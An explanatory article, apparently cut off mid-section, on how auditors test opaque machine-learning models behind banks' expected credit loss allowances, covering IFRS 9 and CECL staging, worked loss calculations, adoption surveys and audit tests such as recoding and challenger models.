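# How auditors evaluate opaque machine learning models behind expected credit loss estimates

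## What an expected credit loss is and who checks it

An expected credit loss (ECL) is the probability-weighted amount that a lender expects to lose from borrowers failing to repay their loans. Banks estimate it at every reporting date and record it on the balance sheet as an allowance, which lowers the stated value of the loans. Any increase in the allowance lowers profit. In *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a study of 26 banking groups by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, the charge for expected losses in 2025 averaged 13% of operating profit before that charge and reached 40% at one bank.

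Banks usually estimate expected credit losses with statistical models. Some now use machine learning for part of the work, which means a computer learns from past loans how a borrower's characteristics relate to default, without anyone specifying the relationship beforehand. An external auditor, an accounting firm independent of the bank, must then decide whether the estimate is reasonable. This applies even if the model is opaque, meaning that the auditor cannot trace how it gets from inputs to output.

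### Why lenders record losses before they happen

Until the late 2010s most banks used an "incurred loss" approach, recording a loss only after a trigger event, such as a borrower losing a job or falling behind on payments. Critics described the resulting allowances during the financial crisis of 2007–09 as "too little, too late". The NCUA (2016), the US regulator of credit unions, and the other federal banking agencies jointly explained that part of the problem was the accounting threshold, under which a bank could not record a loss it expected until that loss was "probable". After the crisis the G20 governments pressed accounting standard setters to change the approach, and the two main ones moved to expected losses.

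The argument for recognising expected losses as soon as a loan is made is that lenders often misprice risk, especially in good times, when they have capital to spare and lend freely. An early allowance makes them bear some of the cost when they decide to lend. *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (Cohen and Edwards, 2017) begins with an objection that Borio and Lowe raised in 2001. If a lender prices risk correctly, the higher interest it charges risky borrowers covers the losses it expects, so a new loan needs no allowance. Beatty and Liao, cited in the same paper, studied 1,370 US banks between 1993 and 2009 and found that recessions cut lending by more at banks that were slow to recognise losses. Slow banks may have differed in other ways too, but the finding fits what supervisors saw in the crisis.

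Another objection, more relevant to auditing, is that an expected loss is a judgement managers can bias, unlike a trigger event, which an outsider can look up. Managers might set aside too much in a good year and release it in a bad one to make profits look steadier. Laeven and Majnoni, whom Cohen and Edwards also cite, studied 1,419 banks in 45 countries from 1988 to 1999 and found that banks made larger provisions when their earnings were higher, which suggests this kind of smoothing. Managers therefore had some discretion well before the present rules. Expected-loss accounting gives them more, so someone outside the bank has to test their judgement.

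### IFRS 9 and CECL

Two sets of rules now govern the estimate. IFRS 9, the international standard, has applied since 2018. The US standard, CECL (current expected credit losses), began to apply in 2020, starting with listed companies. Both require a bank to consider past experience, current conditions and reasonable forecasts, but they differ in how far into the future the bank must count expected losses.

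Under IFRS 9, a loan sits in one of three stages. A new loan normally starts in stage 1, where the bank records only 12-month expected losses. These are the whole loss that would follow from a default within the next 12 months, however long the loss takes to emerge, weighted by the chance of that default. IFRS Community, an accounting reference site, points out that they are not the cash the bank expects to miss over those 12 months.

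The loan moves to stage 2 once its credit risk has increased significantly since the bank first recorded it, and the bank must then recognise expected losses over the loan's whole remaining life. Accountants call this a significant increase in credit risk, or SICR. Under the standard published by the IFRS Foundation, the bank compares the risk of default now with the risk of default at the start. A change in the size of the expected loss does not count, so a fall in the value of a mortgaged house matters only if it makes default more likely. The bank must presume a significant increase once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless it has good evidence to rebut this. It cannot simply wait for late payments if it can obtain forward-looking information without undue cost. If the risk later recedes, the loan returns to the 12-month measure.

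Stage 3 holds loans that are already credit-impaired. The bank still records lifetime losses but now calculates interest income on the loan's value minus the allowance.

Under CECL, which has no stages, a US lender records lifetime expected losses from the day it makes the loan. Neither system changes how much borrowers eventually fail to repay. The NCUA and its fellow agencies say that CECL changes the timing of the expense. The US rules also let a lender choose its method, as long as it can support the result. It may multiply probabilities and losses, as in the example below, apply historical loss rates, or discount expected cash flows.

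### One loan, worked through

The most common way to build the estimate has three parts:

**ECL = PD × LGD × EAD**

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed at the time of default. Suppose a bank estimates that a borrower who owes 10,000 has a 2% chance of defaulting in the next 12 months, and it expects to recover half of the debt after a default. LGD is then 50%, and the 12-month expected loss is 0.02 × 0.50 × 10,000 = 100.

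This loan will almost certainly lose either nothing or about 5,000, so the expected loss of 100 makes sense only as an average across many loans. Among 1,000 similar loans, the bank would expect 20 defaults and a total loss of 100,000. Even if the model is exactly right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults would vary by chance between about 11 and 29 in most years. The true spread is wider because a recession hits many borrowers together. A single year's losses are therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

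Now let the chance of default over the loan's whole remaining life be 8%. The lifetime expected loss is 0.08 × 0.50 × 10,000 = 400 before discounting. Discounting matters because IFRS 9 requires the bank to allow for the time value of money, and the fuller formula adds up the years:

**Lifetime ECL = Σ (PDₜ × LGDₜ × EADₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ**

Here PDₜ is the probability of default in year *t*, and *r* is the loan's effective interest rate. Discounting reduces the 400 to about 355 if the 8% is split into 2% for each of four years, the balance stays at 10,000, and *r* is 5%.

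Leaving discounting aside, the US lender records 400 on the first day. The lender under IFRS 9 records 100, then 400 once the loan counts as significantly riskier. This jump can happen on a day when none of the three inputs changes. Suppose the default risk over these years is now 8%, but the bank expected only 3.5% for the same years when it made the loan. If the bank treats a doubling of default risk as significant, it moves the loan to stage 2 and records 400. Another bank with the same loan and models might require a tripling, so it would leave the loan in stage 1 and record 100. Both can be within the rules, because IFRS 9 does not set a number for "significant".

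This calculation uses the PD model twice, as a multiplier and in the comparison that selects the stage. A small error near the threshold can therefore quadruple the figure for a loan or cut it to a quarter. Under CECL, the same error would change the figure only in proportion to the error's size.

In the published accounts of the banks that Forvis Mazars studied, allowances at the end of 2025 averaged 0.16% of stage 1 loans, 3.41% of stage 2 loans and 37.7% of stage 3 loans. The stage 2 average is about twenty times the stage 1 average. Much of that gap reflects riskier borrowers, and only some of it comes from the switch from counting 12 months of expected losses to counting lifetime losses. In the first quarter of 2026, stage 2 loans made up 9.29% of lending at the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises, down from 9.76% a year earlier (ECB, 2026).

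The estimate has to be an unbiased average over a range of possible outcomes, so many banks run their models under several economic scenarios and weight the results. If the 12-month PD is 2% in the central forecast (weight 60%), 1.5% in an upturn (20%) and 5% in a recession (20%), the weighted PD is 2.5% and the expected loss rises from 100 to 125, because recessions add more defaults than upturns remove. Managers may then add a post-model adjustment, or overlay, to cover something the model misses, such as a shock with no precedent in its data. Forvis Mazars found that these adjustments came to 9% of allowances at the end of 2025, down from 12% two years earlier.

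The UK audit regulator, the FRC, reports in *IFRS 9 Banking Audit Methodology Application* (2023) that banks often keep separate models for PD, LGD and EAD and combine the results to estimate expected credit losses. They may also run different versions for mortgages, credit cards and company loans. A bank may use machine learning in just one of these models, with ordinary calculations before and after it.

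### Who checks the figure, and for whom

A model's developers test it first. The bank's validators, who must be independent of the developers, then check that the model performs as intended and that the bank understands the model's limits. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the bank's controls work, including those over models. Management remains responsible for the estimate in the accounts, and the board's audit committee oversees both management and the auditors.

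Unlike these people, who all work for the bank, the external auditor must be independent of it in fact and in appearance, even though the bank pays the fee. *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes the auditor's basic obligation as being to investors and places it above the relationship with the company's management. Shareholders, bondholders and other creditors cannot inspect the loan book themselves, so they rely on the auditor to have tested management's account of it.

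A bank supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve or the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, has a different purpose, which is to keep the bank from failing. An allowance that is too small overstates the bank's capital, which absorbs losses, so supervisors examine how banks measure expected losses when judging whether their capital is adequate. They may draw on the work of internal and external auditors. An auditor cannot simply favour a larger allowance, because the accounting rules call for an unbiased amount and an allowance that is too large also misleads investors.

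The audit regulator inspects the audit firms. Its inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for the opinion, but they do not calculate an allowance themselves. For its 2023 review, the FRC compared the methods of the four largest firms and read working papers from one bank audit by each. Two of the four banks were in the FTSE 100.

Six parties check the figure, but they provide less protection than six independent checks would, because they rely on each other's work. The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, explains in its *Supplemental note to External audits of banks* (2020) that auditing every element of an ECL estimate in detail is usually impractical and sometimes impossible, so the external auditor will want to rely in part on the bank's own controls, after testing them. If the validators miss a flaw and the auditor's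 tests of their work do not expose it, the supervisor who later draws on the audit may miss it too.

### What an audit opinion claims

In an audit opinion, the auditor states that a bank's financial statements as a whole present its position fairly "in all material respects". Two ideas limit that claim, and both are important when part of the evidence comes from an opaque model.

Auditors provide reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high level of assurance that falls short of absolute. They must collect enough good evidence to reduce the risk of approving materially wrong accounts to an appropriately low level. An expected credit loss is a forecast, and nobody can look up next year's defaults, so the auditor assesses whether the estimate was reasonable given the information available at the reporting date. A complex estimate usually has a range of reasonable answers. The Basel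 Committee's *External audit* (2026), its current guidance on the subject, suggests that audit committees ask the auditor where in that range the bank's figure falls.

The other is materiality. The auditor's report on the 2025 accounts of Izola Bank (2025), a Maltese lender, treats an error as material if it would probably change or influence the economic decisions of a "reasonably knowledgeable person" who relies on the statements. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at €50 million for a large bank. If a flaw in the PD model understates the allowance by €30 million, the auditor can still give a clean opinion, unless that error and others together exceed the threshold. Errors on individual loans can also cancel out. A model that rates half the borrowers too harshly and half too leniently may give a sound total, which is what the accounts report, even though a rejected loan applicant would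 have good reason to complain about the model.

So an unqualified opinion does not certify that the model is right, or even give a separate opinion on the allowance. Auditors' reports often list the hardest areas as "key audit matters", and loan losses are a natural candidate at banks, but the report on Izola Bank includes the usual statement that the auditor gives no separate opinion on such matters. Conversely, the accounts can be materially wrong even if the model is well built, because the bank may give it incomplete data, set the SICR threshold badly or add an overlay it cannot justify.

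The auditor's task is in one respect easier than a full scientific evaluation of the model, because the auditor needs confidence only in a total, within a tolerance, at one date. Direct evidence about the total can therefore be strong support even if the model's inner workings stay obscure. But the auditor needs positive evidence, and failing to find anything wrong with a model does not in itself provide a reasonable basis for an opinion. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who cannot obtain that basis must either disclaim an opinion, which means stating publicly that they cannot give one, or withdraw from the audit.

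### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a "black box" for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The model may be too complex to follow. A traditional PD model might add up a dozen borrower characteristics, each with a fixed weight. An auditor can read the weights and ask whether a missed payment should count for more than a recent change of address. A machine learning model may instead combine several hundred small decision trees, leaving the auditor with nothing comparable to read even if the bank hands over all the code and records. Software can explain an output by attributing it to particular inputs, but the explanation may be inaccurate. ECL models can also be complex without machine learning. The Basel Committee lists many sources of complexity in ECL models generally, including varied data, intricate links between assumptions, and components that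 banks first built for other regulatory purposes.

A simple model can also be opaque if a vendor owns it and withholds the code or data behind it. The Basel Committee warns that purchased models, like bespoke ones, can be poorly designed or unfit for the bank's purpose. The bank may not have the code or data either, in which case a more skilled audit team still could not inspect them. Either the bank has to negotiate access with the vendor, or the auditor has to find evidence that does not depend on seeing inside the model.

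Sometimes the difficulty lies with the auditor. A specialist could inspect the model and follow it, but the audit team has no such specialist, or the accounts are due in three weeks. The Basel Committee expects auditors to bring in experts, for example in credit risk modelling, economic forecasting and the design of data systems, and to allow enough time to challenge management properly. From the outside, a lack of expertise or time looks much like complexity, since in both cases the team reports that it could not trace how the model reached its result. A fair way to tell them apart is to ask whether a competent specialist with full access and ample time could have traced it, in which case the remedy is more staff and money.

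A bank's auditor normally has a right to the bank's records, and the bank has a strong reason to honour it because the auditor can otherwise disclaim an opinion on the accounts. The auditor therefore has better access than many outside assessors, who see only what a developer chooses to show them. If the bank built the model itself, withheld code or data should seldom be the main obstacle. If the audit is also properly staffed, the remaining difficulty is the model's complexity. The auditor can inspect the whole model and still be unable to explain why it gives one borrower a 2% chance of default and another 8%.

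## How far machine learning is used in loss estimates

Some lenders use machine learning to calculate expected credit losses, but they are probably a minority, and they often use it for only one step. The most direct official statement is in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which draws on what supervisors learn from the banks they oversee. It describes AI in credit risk management as "still in its infancy" overall, but adds that some firms use it in provisioning, which means setting the loss allowance. It does not give the number of firms. Its example is gradient boosting, a technique that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

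Most of the available figures cover activities related to loss estimation. Banks use machine learning in lending decisions, where a score helps decide whether an applicant gets a loan and at what price. They use it less in internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which determine how much capital a bank must hold and require a supervisor's permission. A loss estimate may reuse parts of either, but a bank can also use machine learning in both without using it to calculate the loss allowance.

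### What the adoption figures count

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association for financial firms, and the accounting firm EY surveyed 43 institutions around the world between January and September 2022. Of these, 52% had machine learning in production for credit risk, 25% were running pilots, 14% planned to use it and 9% had no plans to (IIF and EY, 2022). IIF and EY asked whether each institution applied "any" such techniques in its credit risk analyses, so a bank that used them only to approve loans, or only to check another model, could answer yes. IIF and EY also caution that the respondents may not represent financial institutions generally.

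Supervisory data suggest that the share is much lower for lending decisions alone. The European Central Bank collects figures on new technology from the large banks it supervises, 110 of them in 2024. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten banks that used AI for credit scoring made up about 67% of those reporting such use in production. That implies that about 15 of the 110 banks, or one in seven, used AI this way. The two surveys differ in region, date and definition, and credit scoring is only part of credit risk, but the gap is still a good reason not to read the 52% as a share of all banks.

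Those ten banks belonged to a group of 13 that supervisors met in 2025. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the group relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, and that no bank let a model keep learning after deployment. This helps auditors, because a model that kept changing during the year would leave no fixed version to test. Nine banks said they had developed their scoring models in-house. Six called these models fully explainable and three partly so, although ECB Banking Supervision found that the banks did not share an understanding of "explainable". Supervisors had picked the 13 from banks that already reported using AI, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

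The best-known British figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75% of 118 firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The survey covered insurers, fund managers and payment firms as well as banks, and the published results do not separate provisioning from other uses. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses, but it suits fraud detection as well as loan data, so the 32% cannot be assigned to credit models.

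The next edition appeared in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, says 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. The regulators cautioned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparison with 2024. Generative AI, which produces text or code, made up 56% of the systems reported. Firms mostly use these systems for work other than estimating losses, and none of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. The rise from 75% to 86% is therefore little evidence about the use of AI in loss models.

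Other recent surveys have the same emphasis. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI. Deloitte surveyed 87 banks and 49 insurers in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa in September 2025. Its summary, *AI Adoption in Financial Institutions*, lists fraud detection and customer experience as the most common uses.

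For capital models, the main source is a consultation that the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking rule-maker, opened in November 2021. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) draws on 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and concludes that banks' use of machine learning was at an early stage. Most banks still relied on forms of regression, the traditional approach, which gives each input a fixed weight. One industry association said in its submission that its members found it hard to show that machine learning met the capital rules, and that corporate lending had too few defaults for an algorithm to learn from.

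The first of these reasons applies less to loss allowances, because IFRS 9 does not require a bank to get a supervisor's approval before changing an ECL model. A bank could therefore use machine learning more freely in its ECL models than in its capital models. But many banks build their ECL models from parts of their capital models, so the cautious choices made in the capital models carry over. The shortage of corporate defaults affects both kinds of model equally.

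### Where it enters the calculation

Published examples of machine learning in ECL are rare. The EBA's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* contains four, all from an audit and consulting firm that answered the same consultation. They use machine learning at different steps, and their effects on the allowance differ considerably.

Many probability of default (PD) estimates begin with a credit score that ranks borrowers from safest to riskiest. The bank divides the ranking into grades and then gives each grade a PD. The EBA found that banks used machine learning mainly to rank borrowers and less to assign probabilities. One respondent said this was because a bank can rank borrowers from a few years of records, whereas the capital rules require probabilities based on long-run averages.

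Suppose a gradient boosting model sorts borrowers into ten grades, and 2% of those in grade four have defaulted each year. The bank then assigns a 2% PD to everyone in grade four. Perhaps nobody can explain why the model put a particular borrower in that grade, but anyone with the records can check the 2% by counting defaults. Poor ranking may have little effect on the total loss estimate while the mix of borrowers stays the same. It matters more under IFRS 9 if the bank also uses changes of grade to decide which loans move to stage 2.

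Banks may use an algorithm even earlier, to choose the borrower characteristics that go into the model. The audit and consulting firm had seen banks use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to find the most predictive characteristics. If the bank then puts the chosen characteristics into an ordinary regression, an auditor can read the finished model even if the selection is hard to retrace.

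**The PD model itself.** One of the firm's four cases concerned the movement of borrowers between credit ratings. The bank estimated the chances of an upgrade, a downgrade and no change, and this was one of three models behind its PD. Such movements matter because they build up a lifetime probability. Take a borrower in a good grade with a 1% chance of default this year and a 10% chance of slipping to a weak grade, where the yearly chance of default is 8%. The probability of default within two years is

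**0.01 + (0.89 × 0.01) + (0.10 × 0.08) = 2.69%**

If the chance of slipping is actually 15%, the answer becomes 3.04%. Correcting the model's error raises the expected loss by 13%, even though the model doesn't predict default directly.

The firm described this model as a multinomial logistic regression "viewed as" a neural network with one hidden layer. It also reported that the coefficient on economic growth had the expected sign, since growth made upgrades more likely relative to downgrades. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a standard regression of this type corresponds to a network with no hidden layer, and a network with a hidden layer would usually have no single coefficient for growth. Judging by the reported coefficient, the model looks more like a conventional regression fitted with machine learning software than an opaque model.

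**LGD and EAD.** In another case, a bank used a decision tree to predict how much of a credit limit a borrower would have drawn at default. The firm classified this under LGD, although the amount drawn normally belongs to EAD. If a customer with a limit of 10,000 owes 4,000 today and the tree predicts that 80% of the limit will be drawn, EAD is 8,000. A prediction of 60% would cut the expected loss by a quarter.

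LGD on mortgages depends heavily on the value of the property, so a modest valuation error can change the estimate considerably. If a borrower owes 180,000 and the house will fetch 150,000, the lender loses 30,000, an LGD of 16.7%. Overvaluing the house by 10%, at 165,000, halves the estimated LGD to 8.3%. Only a few respondents told the EBA that they used machine learning to value collateral, but supervisors in several countries believed the practice was more common than the responses indicated. In one country, an outside provider was building the system. The supervisors' doubts suggest that consultation responses can understate use, although a survey of volunteers may overstate it.

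One bank used an "adjusted" logistic regression to set the threshold for a significant increase in credit risk (SICR), which moves a loan from stage 1 to stage 2. The threshold depended on the borrower's rating when the bank made the loan and the rating at the date of the ECL calculation. The bank then scored each borrower and moved those whose scores passed the threshold to stage 2.

A lower threshold can have a large effect on the allowance for a whole portfolio. A portfolio of 1,000 loans like the one in the earlier worked example, all in stage 1, has a combined expected loss of 100,000. If a lower threshold moves 50 of them to stage 2, where the expected loss is 400 each, the allowance rises by 15,000, or 15%.

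The bank checked that the data processing and training worked as designed, and looked at which scenarios led to a breach of the threshold. It also ran a sanity check on pairs of borrowers with the same rating today but different original ratings. The borrower who started with the better rating has deteriorated more and should have the higher score. IFRS 9 requires comparing present risk with original risk, so a model that failed this check would be plainly wrong. But the check tests only the order of the scores. If every threshold were too high, each pair could still be in the right order while too few loans moved to stage 2.

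A bank can train a PD model on observed defaults, but no one observes a "significant" increase in risk, so the bank has to train an algorithm that identifies such increases on a substitute, such as later default or late payment. The firm did not explain which outcome this bank had used. The choice depends on how the bank interprets the accounting rule, and an algorithm can predict the chosen outcome accurately even if that interpretation is wrong.

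This model may still be easy to inspect. If its only inputs are the two ratings and the scale has ten grades, there are only 100 possible combinations, and an auditor could print the result for each one. However, the ratings could come from an opaque model.

**Grouping of loans.** Banks often estimate losses for groups of similar loans. In the remaining case, the bank kept the groups its staff had drawn up for the PD model and checked them with an algorithm that combined gradient boosting and linear regression. The algorithm mostly reproduced the existing groups. In a very few instances it merged two groups that the modellers thought should stay separate for business reasons, and the firm concluded that nobody should follow the algorithm blindly. That may be right, but later defaults, rather than business reasons, would show which grouping predicts losses better.

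Merging groups of loans with different PDs can cause an error that appears only when the bank's mix of loans changes. Suppose one group of 1,000 loans has a PD of 1% and another of the same size has a PD of 5%. The separate groups and a merged group with an average PD of 3% both give 60 expected defaults. If new lending shifts the mix to 500 safer loans and 1,500 riskier ones, the separate groups give 80 expected defaults, but the merged group still gives 60.

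Some banks use machine learning only in a challenger model, a second model built to test the one that produces the reported figure. Respondents told the EBA that they used such models to question the choice of variables and to provide a benchmark. The industry association said that one organisation had challenged a new PD model for unsecured consumer loans with a convolutional neural network, a type of model best known for analysing images. Both examples come from capital modelling, but the arrangement would work the same way for ECL. The bank can report a figure from a model that people can interpret, and an opaque challenger affects the allowance only if someone changes the main model or adds an adjustment because of its results.

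How many of these cases count as machine learning depends on the definition. The EBA's follow-up report focused on models with many parameters and left out regressions and simple decision trees. By that standard, of the audit and consulting firm's four cases, only the grouping algorithm clearly qualifies, and the bank used it as a check. It is also the only ECL use that the EBA mentions in its account of current practice. A broader definition would count all four cases, including some models an auditor could easily understand. Adoption figures are therefore a poor measure of how often auditors face opaque models.

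### What published accounts disclose

A lender's annual report may not show whether it uses machine learning. IFRS 7, the international standard on disclosures about financial instruments, requires a lender to explain the inputs, assumptions and estimation techniques behind its expected credit losses, along with any changes in technique during the year. It does not require the lender to name the algorithm. A note that refers to "statistical models" could describe a regression with ten variables or several hundred decision trees.

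A reader cannot infer a lender's allowance method from what it writes about its technology. A company might approve every loan with a machine learning score, tell investors so, and then set its allowance by applying historical loss rates to each year's lending, as the US rules allow. A bank that never mentions machine learning in its annual report may still rely on a purchased score that uses it.

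The auditor's published report adds little information about whether a bank uses machine learning. For each key audit matter, called a "critical audit matter" in the United States, the auditor explains why the area was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. These explanations may mention complex models and significant judgement, but ECL estimates involve both even at banks that use no machine learning. Someone with access to the bank's records has to trace each model on the bank's list to the reported figure to find out whether an algorithm affects the allowance, and at which step.

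## How an auditor tests a loss model

After tracing which models feed the allowance, the auditor gathers evidence that the figure is reasonable. Most of the tests for this are older than machine learning. Several work as well on an opaque model as on a simple one, because they compare numbers and do not require the auditor to understand how the model produced them. Each test also leaves some uncertainty, and some leave more when the model uses gradient-boosted trees.

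### Three ways to test an estimate

International and US auditing standards offer the same three approaches to testing an estimate, alone or in combination. Auditors can test how management made the estimate, develop an independent estimate for comparison, or use evidence from events after the reporting date. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote the international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The PCAOB adopted the US equivalent, *AS 2501*, in December 2018, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it in July 2019.

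The accounts are due long before an auditor could count the next year's defaults. The IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised) Implementation* (2020), a set of worked examples, includes a card portfolio in which an account is in default once a payment is 90 days late. A customer who was up to date on 31 December cannot default before the end of March, so if the auditor signs the report in late February, none of those customers can have defaulted yet. Missed payments in January are some evidence, but under AS 2501 events after the reporting date count only to the extent that they reflect conditions at that date. If a large local employer closes without warning in February, the missed payments that follow do not make December's estimate unreasonable.

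An independent estimate of the whole allowance is also rare. The Global Public Policy Committee's *Considerations for the Audit of Expected Credit Losses* (2017), a paper by the six largest audit networks, argues that the volume of data and the bank's own knowledge of its borrowers are likely to rule it out. It adds that two banks with identical loans could report significantly different allowances and both be reasonable, since IFRS 9 relies on each bank's expectations about the economy. The audit networks have an interest in this conclusion, because checking a client's estimate is probably cheaper than producing a separate one. However, the point about identical loans follows from the accounting rules. The IAASB's examples and the Basel Committee's 2020 note on auditing expected credit losses also both assume that auditors will mainly test management's process.

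Under AS 2501, testing the process means evaluating the bank's methods, data and significant assumptions. An assumption is normally significant if a small change in it moves the estimate a lot, if managers could easily bias it, or if nobody can observe the true value. The auditor can also develop independent figures for parts of the calculation. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff publication, gives the example of keeping the company's method and substituting the auditor's own assumptions. Anything the auditor takes from the company needs the same testing, so the reliability of an independent estimate that uses the bank's data depends on how well the auditor tested that data.

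### Why the auditor tests controls as well

A control is a check that the bank operates, such as a nightly count to confirm that every card account has reached the model, or a rule that nobody may change the model without a second person's approval. Auditors distinguish tests of controls from substantive procedures, which test the figures directly. The Basel Committee expects that substantive procedures alone will usually not provide enough evidence about expected credit losses, so auditors should also test the controls they intend to rely on. The Committee kept this expectation when it reissued the 2020 note as part of its consolidated guidelines in January 2026. It cannot set auditing standards, and it addresses the guidance to banks' audit committees, which can ask the auditor to explain any departure.

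The limits of sampling partly explain the expectation. Suppose a fault in a data feed affects 2% of accounts, and the auditor checks 60 accounts chosen at random. There is about a 30% chance that the sample includes none of the affected accounts. An automated control that compares every record every night would catch the fault if it works, and the auditor can test whether it does.

To test a control, an auditor examines its design and then checks whether it operated throughout the period. For a model, the relevant controls cover independent validation, code changes, input data and adjustments to the output. The Basel Committee wants auditors to do this testing early in the year, because an auditor who discovers in January that a control failed has little time to gather other evidence. If the auditor cannot gather enough, they must either disclaim an opinion or issue a qualified one, which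 approves the accounts except for a named matter.

Auditors cannot rely on good controls alone either. Minutes may record that a committee approved a model even though no member asked a difficult question. Strict controls over changes will also preserve a method even if it is bad. PCAOB standards therefore require substantive procedures on every significant account, however strong the controls appear.

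### Tracing the data and reading the code

One invented portfolio will serve for the remaining tests. A bank has £5bn of credit card lending, all in stage 1. Its gradient-boosted model estimates each customer's probability of default over the next 12 months, and the average is 3.0%. The bank expects to lose 70% of what a defaulting customer owes. Leaving out discounting,

**Allowance = £5bn × 3.0% × 70% = £105m**

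The auditor has set materiality at £20m. With these figures, an error of about 0.57 percentage points in the average PD would be material.

The auditor begins with the data. In the IAASB's credit card example, the auditor uses sensitivity analysis to find the fields that matter most, including balances, credit limits, credit bureau scores, payment records and arrears. The auditor then samples records from the model's input and traces each field to supporting evidence. It also helps to trace accounts from the card ledger to the model, because a sample of the model's inputs cannot include an account that never reached it.

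For a boosted model, the auditor needs to test both the current customer records that the bank uses to produce this year's PDs and the historical records it used to build the trees. The IAASB warns that banks may not have applied financial-reporting controls to the historical records. Boosting software also tends to hide data faults. Common packages automatically send a missing value down one branch of each tree, so a broken feed produces plausible PDs where other software might stop with an error. An input may matter only in combination with another, so a field that looks unimportant by itself can still affect many customers' PDs.

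Tracing proves that the sampled facts are correct, but not that they are suitable for training the model. The Basel Committee notes that loss data may come entirely from a stable economy. Every record could be accurate, and the model would still have been trained without any data from a recession.

In a code review, a specialist reads the programs that prepare the data, train the model and calculate the allowance, and compares them with the documentation. One serious error is leakage, in which the training data include information the bank learned only after a customer defaulted, such as a transfer to the collections department. The model then appears very accurate on past data but does worse on current customers, for whom that information does not exist yet.

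The specialist can also read the finished model if it is a regression. The program that trains boosted trees may be only a few dozen lines long, and the trees come from the data. Correct code can therefore produce trees with absurd relationships, which reading the code would not reveal.

The most detailed published list of tests for this kind of model is in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (2025), by De Palma, Di Maria and three colleagues at the Italian bank UniCredit, who present the views as their own. They wrote the programme for internal auditors, who give no opinion on the accounts, so it has no equivalent of the £20m threshold and covers matters such as fairness to applicants that have little bearing on the allowance. Many of its technical checks transfer easily to an external audit, including comparing the code with the documentation and checking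 that the model gives the same results in production, where the bank uses it, as it gave in development. De Palma and colleagues expect the comparison with production to matter less for machine learning, because modern platforms copy the whole trained model across and nobody has to rewrite it.

### Recoding the model and rebuilding part of it

In recoding, the auditor writes a separate program that follows the bank's documented method, runs it on the bank's data and compares the results. This sounds hard for an opaque model but is fairly easy. A boosted model starts with a base score and adds a small amount from each tree, depending on the branch into which the customer falls. Take a base score of −3.5 and three trees that contribute +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2. The total is −3.0, and the usual conversion gives

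**PD = 1 / (1 + e³) = 4.7%**

A real model may have 500 trees, but the arithmetic is the same. An auditor who exports the trees can repeat the sum for every customer. If the answers match the bank's, its system has applied the trained model correctly. The auditor can also check that the trees come from the data and method in the documentation. This means retraining the model on the historical data with the bank's settings and the same starting point for any random choices.

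De Palma and colleagues recommend that internal auditors work in the same computing environment as the developers, since different software versions can produce different results. A shared environment makes an exact match easier, but any fault in the shared software will appear in both sets of results. An external auditor who uses separate software gets a more independent check but spends time on small differences that turn out to be harmless.

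By recoding the model, an auditor can confirm that the bank calculated its estimate correctly, but not that its method is sound. Suppose the bank left all the accounts it had sold to debt collectors out of its training data. Those customers had mostly defaulted, so the model's PDs are too low. The auditor's program, trained on the same records, will still reproduce the £105m exactly. PCAOB staff say a common deficiency in audits of smaller companies' estimates is that auditors only ask questions and repeat the arithmetic.

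A partial rebuild can find this error. The auditor reconstructs one component and changes a choice the bank made. If the auditor puts the sold accounts back and retrains the model, the average PD might rise from 3.0% to 3.5%, which would raise the allowance by £17.5m, to £122.5m. This measures the effect of the omission without requiring the auditor to understand the model's individual trees. However, the test covers only the choices the auditor thinks of changing.

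Components outside the boosted model may be easier to rebuild. The IAASB suggests comparing modelled LGD with recent sales of defaulted debt. If buyers paid 25p for each pound owed and the bank had recovered nothing before the sale, the loss was 75%. Using 75% instead of 70% would add £7.5m to the allowance. A bank may sell only its worst debts, though, so the auditor needs to know which ones it kept. In the IAASB's card example, the auditor also compares the card lifetimes the bank assumes with how long customers kept their cards. That auditor saw the greatest risks in the EAD models and in management's choice of economic scenarios. A real card audit could easily go wrong by concentrating on an unusual PD model and neglecting both.

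### A challenger model and a range

A challenger model replaces both the bank's method and its choices. Suppose the auditor's specialist builds a logistic regression with 15 inputs and gets an average PD of 3.4%. The specialist then tries other defensible years of data and economic forecasts, and gets averages from 2.8% to 3.6%.

| Basis | Average PD | Allowance | Difference from the bank's figure |
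|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the auditor's range | 2.8% | £98m | −£7m |
| Bank's boosted model | 3.0% | £105m | none |
| Auditor's challenger | 3.4% | £119m | +£14m |
| Top of the auditor's range | 3.6% | £126m | +£21m |

The bank's figure is inside the range, so this test gives the auditor no reason to call it misstated. The test does not prove the figure is right to within £20m, because the range is £28m wide.

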